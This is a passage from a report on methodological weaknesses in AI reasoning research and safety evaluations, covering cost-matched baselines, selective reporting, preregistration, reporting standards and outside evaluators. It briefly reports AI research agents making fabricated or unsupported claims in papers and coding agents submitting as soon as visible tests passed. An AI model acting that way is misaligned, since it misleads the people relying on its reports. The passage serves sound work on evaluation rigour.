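Progress in models is also weak evidence of which ingredient caused it. Hariri and colleagues note that two recent reasoning models may differ simultaneously in their training data, style of reasoning, computing budget and way of combining answers. The later model can be much better without anyone outside the company knowing which change mattered. A company can also discard a technique that fails its internal tests without telling anyone, so weak published research on methods need not slow its progress.

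Chain of thought and majority voting, two of the basic ideas in the literature, both produce real gains, and developers now train models to write long reasoning instead of relying on a prompt to elicit it. The evidence is weak mostly for the elaborate procedures built on them, such as debate between identical copies of a model or several rounds of self-critique.

The First Proof results show a clear improvement in models, but the benefit from a method is unclear. ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. The two extra solutions are useful to a mathematician who needs them, but $1,888 would pay for about 52 runs of Astra alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the harness's design contributed. First Proof itself attributes the improvement to extra computation. A system built on Kimi K3,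 an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), also cost about $2,000, but the spending did not make up for the weaker model, and all of its submissions contained major errors.

*AI co-mathematician* (2026) has a similar gap. Its system solved 23 of the 48 private problems on the original Tier 4, a record at the time. Epoch AI ran the test without letting the developers see the problems, which rules out tuning on them. The paper acknowledges that the system probably cost more to run than earlier ones, so the record doesn't show how much the system's design contributed.

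### Speed, missing failures and a precedent from image research

Researchers who propose a method usually also run the comparison used to judge it, and a positive result is easier to publish. This can bias the literature even if nobody cheats. A team has more reason to look for mistakes in its own code after a disappointing score than to look for them in the baseline after a good one.

Errors are harder to catch when models are withdrawn quickly. Four of the eight models in Sarkar's study went offline within ten weeks of the measurements, so nobody can now repeat the study as designed. Rushed testing can also lower scores. Grok 4 scored 2% when Epoch AI tested it on 48 Tier 4 problems soon after its release in July 2025, but connection errors affected eight of those problems. Because the test was urgent, Epoch AI sent the eight straight to scoring, where they generally counted as wrong.

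Unreported failures also make results hard to judge. AI systems have solved several open mathematical problems, but a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance and gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. This is a real achievement on questions no human had answered, and because the other 66 attempts were also reported, readers can judge how often to expect such a success.

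Metric learning, an area of machine learning, had a similar problem. It trains a model to place similar images close together, so that a search for one photo of a bird finds others of the same species. By 2020, papers in the field often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested old and new methods with the same network and equally careful tuning, and found that the improvements over time were marginal at best. Some papers had paired their new method with a stronger network than the older methods had used. This confused a better model with a better method, and the same confusion makes reasoning papers hard to interpret.

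Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers from across machine learning without using the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (64%). A failed attempt doesn't prove that the original authors picked a favourable result, because the paper may have left out details that even a competent replicator needs.

### AI agents as experimenters and auditors

AI agents now run many experiments, which could make selective reporting either more common or easier to catch. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence on both possibilities.

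Agents that write papers do make claims they cannot support. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MLReplicate, a benchmark of 45 manuscripts written by six automated research systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of them, and human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. Automated reviewers are also unreliable. In another project, the share of AI-written papers judged comparable to human work ranged from about 14% to 82% depending on which model judged them.

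Unsupported claims differ from selected results, however. None of these studies measured selection, which would require comparing every run in an agent's log with the runs it reported. The nearest evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs. In that benchmark, 97.4% of runs ended before using half the token budget, and agents tended to submit as soon as the visible tests passed. This loosely resembles the early stopping that Simmons and colleagues simulated, though an agent that stops early may also miss a better result.

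Agents are still limited as auditors. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and specified one result from each for an agent to reproduce. A separate model checked the logs and treated the agent's report as unverified. Numbers copied from the paper scored zero.

| What the original authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
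| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

These figures take the best result from four agents in each row, so no single agent achieved all three. Across all agents, 73 of 400 runs succeeded. None of the four was among the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which might do considerably better. Computing time was rarely the limit, since failed runs used only 29% of their allowance on average.

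At these success rates, an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it. Suppose a fifth of papers contain a false claim, and an agent reproduces half of the sound papers and none of the false ones. Of 100 papers, it will fail on all 20 false ones and on 40 of the 80 sound ones. Only 20 of its 60 failures involve a false claim, so a person still has to check each one. The organisers of a 2026 reproduction challenge at ICML, another large conference, did this for every result that an agent claimed to have refuted.

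Audits are nevertheless becoming easier to run. Mirzaei ran the main experiments on the two smaller models using one computer without a graphics processor. Sarkar used only saved outputs and logs to examine seven claims and assumptions from the original study, and found strong support for just one. When authors save their raw outputs, changing a scoring rule takes minutes. Of 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues' software could classify, a third came with code, data and a trained model.

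### How common these practices are

Nobody knows what share of papers on reasoning methods report a gain that depends on such choices. The known cases are a poor basis for an estimate because auditors tend to pick famous papers or suspicious results. The three coding agents and seven reinforcement-learning papers that had problems were not a random sample. Audits that find nothing wrong are also less likely to be published, which could also bias an estimate.

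Auditing about 100 randomly chosen papers would be enough to estimate the share with problems to within 10 percentage points, if auditors could agree on what counts as a problem. Nagy and colleagues' account of the psychology surveys suggests they would find it hard to agree.

Even a perfect audit would miss some of the evidence. A paper's code and outputs may show that the reported variant scored 74%, but not that the researchers tried eleven others and deleted them. Estimates based on published material can therefore reveal weak baselines, missing questions and unequal budgets. They can't show how many variants the researchers discarded unless the researchers recorded the number.

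## What a trustworthy report would contain

Several groups have proposed what a paper or safety report should disclose, because later audits can't recover everything researchers leave out. Each covers only some of the choices that distort scores, but together the proposals cover most of them.

### Nine items and the choices they restrain

| What the report gives | The choice it restrains |
|---|---|
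| The full list of test questions, with every exclusion and its reason | Testing on a favourable subset |
| The number of variants tried, with their scores | Reporting the luckiest variant |
| The questions used for tuning, kept separate from the test | Tuning on the questions that produce the final score |
| Accuracy at several levels of computation | Picking a budget that flatters a method or hides an ability |
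| Every point at which the method or its scoring uses a correct answer | Relying on oracle labels or an oracle-style metric |
| A confidence interval for the paired difference | Presenting noise as a gain |
| The mean and spread over several seeds | Reporting a lucky run |
| A self-consistency baseline at the same total cost | Comparing with something weaker or cheaper |
| Raw outputs, prompts and code | Choosing a scoring rule after seeing which one helps |

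The question list is the cheapest item. A sentence about the three HumanEval problems without example tests would have prevented years of mismatched comparisons.

The number of variants is harder to verify. Yang and Chen point out that a declared count does not prove that researchers fixed the set of variants before seeing any results. A team may truthfully report six prompts but have written the sixth after reading the model's mistakes on the fifth. Publishing all six scores is better than publishing only the count, because readers can then see whether the best score stood out from the rest.

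Two proposals on tuning work best together. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning settings such as temperature separately for each model and then keeping them the same across tasks, so that the baseline isn't run with a setting that suits only its competitor. But tuning on the test questions would still favour settings that scored well by chance, so Hariri and colleagues require researchers to set every adjustable value using other questions.

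McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of computation budgets, document and justify choices such as resubmission and feedback, and compare successive models at equal budgets over a wide shared range. Scores at the low end show what someone with little money could do with the model, and scores at the high end show what a well-funded group could do.

Such a curve need not cost much more than its most expensive point. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so one long run also gave a result for every smaller budget. They then checked whether scores were still rising at the largest budget, *B*, by calculating

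*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the score in percentage points. They describe remaining growth as weak if *g* is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million has a *g* of 3/0.301, or about 10, so the test stopped too early to find its limit.

These curves count any correct submission, so a curve for ordinary users would have to score the answer the system would have returned at each budget.

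The token count should also include the tokens used to score answers, decide when to stop and make the final choice, as Hariri and colleagues recommend. Two methods that each draw 40 samples can have very different token counts. If one counts votes and the other has a model compare every pair of answers, the second makes 40 × 39/2 = 780 comparisons that the first doesn't.

To show how a method uses correct answers, a paper has to describe the whole path from the question to the submitted answer. Hariri and colleagues want that description to include the stopping rule, the tie-breaking rule and what the system returns when it can't read any of the answers. Such a description would have shown readers at once that the self-correction loops of 2023 used the answer key to decide when to stop.

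### Intervals, seeds and baselines

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, drew on statistical theory and experimental design to show researchers how to measure the precision of language-model tests. When two methods answer the same questions, the most useful interval is for the difference between them. Suppose a method gets 68% of 400 questions right and a majority vote gets 67%. The method alone is right on *b* = 30 questions, and the vote alone on *c* = 26. The difference *d* is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 1 point, and its standard error is

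√(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/*n*) ≈ 1.9 points.

If the two scores had come from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 3.3 points. Pairing makes the comparison much more precise without extra data. The 95% interval still runs from −2.7 to +4.7 points, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation. In the published AIME results they compiled, the number of answers per question ranged from one to 64.

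An interval also has to match the claim it supports. If a paper claims that its result would hold up in a rerun, Hariri and colleagues require reruns of the method, not just a bootstrap over saved answers.

The default baseline should be a vote among sampled answers that uses the same total compute. Where a vote isn't possible, the baseline could be several drafts and a simple rule for choosing among them. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, also recommend including an open model as a baseline. Other researchers can still run an open model after a company withdraws its commercial ones.

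Released materials are useful only if they work. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 software-engineering papers that centred on language models. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and came with materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five papers' results could be fully reproduced. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by packaging their code with the software it needs and giving instructions for running it on rented machines.

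For an exact replay, Hariri and colleagues would save the raw outputs, the signals the method used to choose an answer, its stopping decisions and an identifier for the random draws behind each attempt.

### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration is a poor fit for existing models because researchers often already know how they behave on public benchmarks. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose fixing an analysis now and running it on the first eligible model released afterward, since nobody knows how an unreleased model will answer.

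The protocol was designed for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of documents. A researcher in such a study can reword the prompt until the labels support the hypothesis. Under the protocol, the researcher develops the prompt on current models, then registers the data, prompt, settings, statistical test and rules for unreadable answers. The registration also defines which future models qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition. It may set a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score so that the researcher doesn't have to use an unsuitable model.

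Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The researchers assumed none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. Across a large set of diaries, the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as "hacked" if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or at least 53% of the second days as lower in calories. They then checked whether the same combination met the threshold on the next model.

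| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked results | 23 | 44 |
| Hacked results that disappeared with the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Share of all usable results that were below the threshold | 88% | 76% |

The last row, calculated from the full results, helps interpret the others. If a hacked result on one model did not help predict the result on the next, about 76% of the diary hacks would disappear simply because most results are below the threshold. The observed 73% is close to that, so many of the diary hacks were probably noise. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 results reached the 59% that a standard one-sided test would require.

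The peer reviews are better evidence that a misleading prompt can affect several models. On the peer reviews, 26% of the hacked results carried over to the next model, compared with the 12% expected if the models were unrelated. The protocol still blocked most of the hacked results. On the diaries, new data with the same model might have worked nearly as well.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven task-and-prompt combinations had produced a false result on the previous model, but six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Four other combinations did, so a researcher who waited for a new model without committing to one analysis in advance could still have searched for a false result and found one.

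In further tests, the protocol blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher chose the most promising combination to register, and at least 50% when only one company's models were eligible. The single-company figures are based on few cases. When simulations included a real difference in calories, testing the next model detected it about as often as testing the same model again. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks.

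A researcher could register many analyses privately and publish the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicate submissions and another makes registrations public after a delay, but neither measure rules this out. Their evidence also comes from only two yes-or-no tasks.

The same protocol could work for reasoning methods if researchers registered the method, baseline, questions and budget together. It would be a strong check on variant selection but a weaker one on the choice of benchmark subset, because questions that favour a method may do so on every model. The next model might also have seen the questions in training, or solve nearly all of them without the method. Testing it on new questions would address the problems of favourable subsets and exposure in training.

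Safety evaluators could commit to a test, and to the score that would trigger stronger safeguards, before they have access to the model.

### One claim written twice

Suppose a team develops a debate method called CrossCheck. The method and all its results are invented. Its abstract might include this sentence:

> CrossCheck improves mathematical reasoning, raising accuracy on competition problems from 62% to 71%.

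Under the standard, the same experiments would support this version:

> CrossCheck solved 68.0% of 400 competition problems, compared with 67.0% for a majority vote over 13 answers and 62.0% for a single answer. Averaged over ten seeds, its lead over the vote is 1.0 point (95% interval −1.5 to +3.5). CrossCheck and the vote each used about 20,000 tokens per problem, including tokens read, and a single answer used 1,500. Doubling the token budget for CrossCheck or the vote raised its score by at most 0.5 points. A random draw with a published seed split the benchmark's 500 problems into these 400 test problems and 100 for tuning. On the tuning problems, the best of six CrossCheck variants scored 71% and a single answer scored 62%. Only that variant ran on the test problems. It crashed on two of them, which count as wrong. No system used a correct answer before final scoring. The scores, outputs,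 prompts and code for all variants are public.

Both versions are accurate. The short one reports a 9-point gain on the tuning problems, which the team used to pick the best of six variants. On new problems the gain is 6 points, and voting alone gives 5 of those points. The longer version shows that CrossCheck is better than a single answer but has no clear advantage over voting.

The longer version would probably attract less attention. It would still help someone choose between the two methods, and the interval does not rule out a small advantage that a larger test could detect.

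### Reporting standards for dangerous-capability tests

Developers of the most capable models publish safety test results in model reports or system cards. Outsiders usually can't repeat these tests, so they depend on the description even more than readers of an ordinary paper do.

The most specific standard is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They wrote it because many reports gave too little information for a third party to judge the quality of a test. It has 28 criteria in six categories for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, and it includes samples of what they consider exemplary reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade existing reports. McCaslin and colleagues expect to update it as testing methods improve.

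*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The developers published those reports before the standard existed, so the comparison measures what they disclosed without being asked, not whether they complied.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a broader guide, AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models on any subject. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the aim is to make tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST took public comments until March 31, 2026. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes recommendations on both the design of benchmark tests and the reporting of results. The recommendations are voluntary.

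A companion document, AI 800-3, recommends estimating uncertainty with a type of regression called a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, which varies randomly around an average. Fitting this regression to the results separates uncertainty due to the choice of questions from uncertainty due to variation between repeated answers to the same question.

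NIST tested the approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. In many cases the approach measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and it estimated how hard each question was. Because the result depends on whether the statistical model fits the data, a report could also give a simple paired interval, which needs fewer assumptions.

These guides are less complete for agents. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, applies partly to agents but leaves their special problems to other guides: agent reliability, the design of the surrounding software and the set-up of the isolated test environment. It also excludes the interpretation of results. Princeton researchers argued in the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that their findings on agent reliability were directly relevant to the draft.

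### Disclosure laws and outside evaluators

Three US states have gone beyond voluntary guidance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

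Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

A safety framework explains how a developer plans to manage risks, so it can be complete without giving the seeds, token budget or discarded variants behind any particular score. The Illinois audits could examine such details, but how much they reveal will depend on what auditors can see and must check.

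Some outside evaluators already have considerable access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of AI automating research and development. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on its process and the differences between the two. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report as it had anticipated in the updated review, and promised another review if other changes affected its opinions. Readers could therefore follow how both the argument and METR's assessment changed.

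In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic.

In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

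Evaluators inside a company may be able to check what no published report can establish, such as whether the company's logs contain runs the report left out. The company still agrees to the scope of their work and controls some redactions, so a report should state what the evaluators asked to see, what they received, and whether the company removed anything that affected the conclusion.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

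Most of the nine items take little extra work, because researchers already have the information. The main expenses are extra seeds and a matched baseline. By Kapoor and colleagues' estimate, ten runs of an agent on SWE-bench would cost more than $80,000. But a larger benchmark needs fewer repeats, and a laboratory that can afford only one run can report a wide interval and make a weaker claim.

The case for secrecy is stronger for safety tests. Publishing questions about biological weapons could help someone build one, and publishing any test lets developers train on it. A developer can instead publish the number of questions, how it chose them and how many it excluded, and give the full list to an outside evaluator. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question, so an auditor could later confirm that the list had stayed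 the same.

Government testers can also hold the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text. This protects the test from leaks, but outsiders have to trust NIST's choice of questions.

Checklists can turn into a formality. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that checklists have limited effect because they rely on authors to describe their own work. The software-engineering papers whose released materials didn't run could each have ticked a box for sharing materials. Baltes and colleagues also cite a study of 72 papers on security and software engineering. Every paper had at least one problem specific to language models, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems found.

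Questions that require a number or a file are harder to answer carelessly than yes-or-no questions. For example, a checklist could replace "Did you report uncertainty?" with "Give the paired interval and the file it comes from" so that reviewers have something to check. They would still have to open some of the files, as the registry administrators who reviewed plans in parapsychology did.

A fixed protocol can also miss new abilities. An evaluator who had committed to ARC Prize's standard software, for example, would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra. Preregistration could make this worse if evaluators treated the registered test as the only one allowed.

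Evaluators can run a fixed test to compare models and a separate open-ended search for the best performance they can get. The search is meant to try many prompts and tools, because an attacker would do the same. Evaluators should still report how many set-ups they tried and confirm the best one on new tasks, so that they don't mistake a lucky result for a dangerous ability. If the confirmation fails on a small set of tasks, a cautious developer might keep the stronger safeguards while it tests on a larger set.

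### What disclosure can fix and what needs a rerun

Clear reporting is enough when the number is correct but readers might misunderstand it. If a company states that a score counts a question as solved when any of 80 attempts is correct, readers can tell without repeating the test that users will see lower accuracy. Reporting the question list, the token budget and the tuning data likewise lets readers see what the researchers measured, but not how the system would perform on other questions or at a higher budget.

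When a paper releases its model outputs, readers can settle other disputes without running the model again. They can recalculate the paired interval, rescore the answers under a different format, or compare the chosen answer with a vote over the same samples. Such a check would have caught the best-of-eight scoring error in Mirzaei's study.

Other problems can be found only by running the system again. A reader can see the baseline's prompt, but usually has to try a better one to learn how much the prompt affects the result. Rerunning the system with new seeds can expose a lucky run, and testing it on new questions can expose a variant that beat undisclosed alternatives by luck.

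When a model scores low on dangerous tasks, an independent team has to try to get more out of it with its own tools and a larger budget, because rerunning the same weak set-up would only confirm the low score. The team needs access to the model before the developer chooses safeguards, since a corrected score that arrives after release can't change how the model was first deployed.
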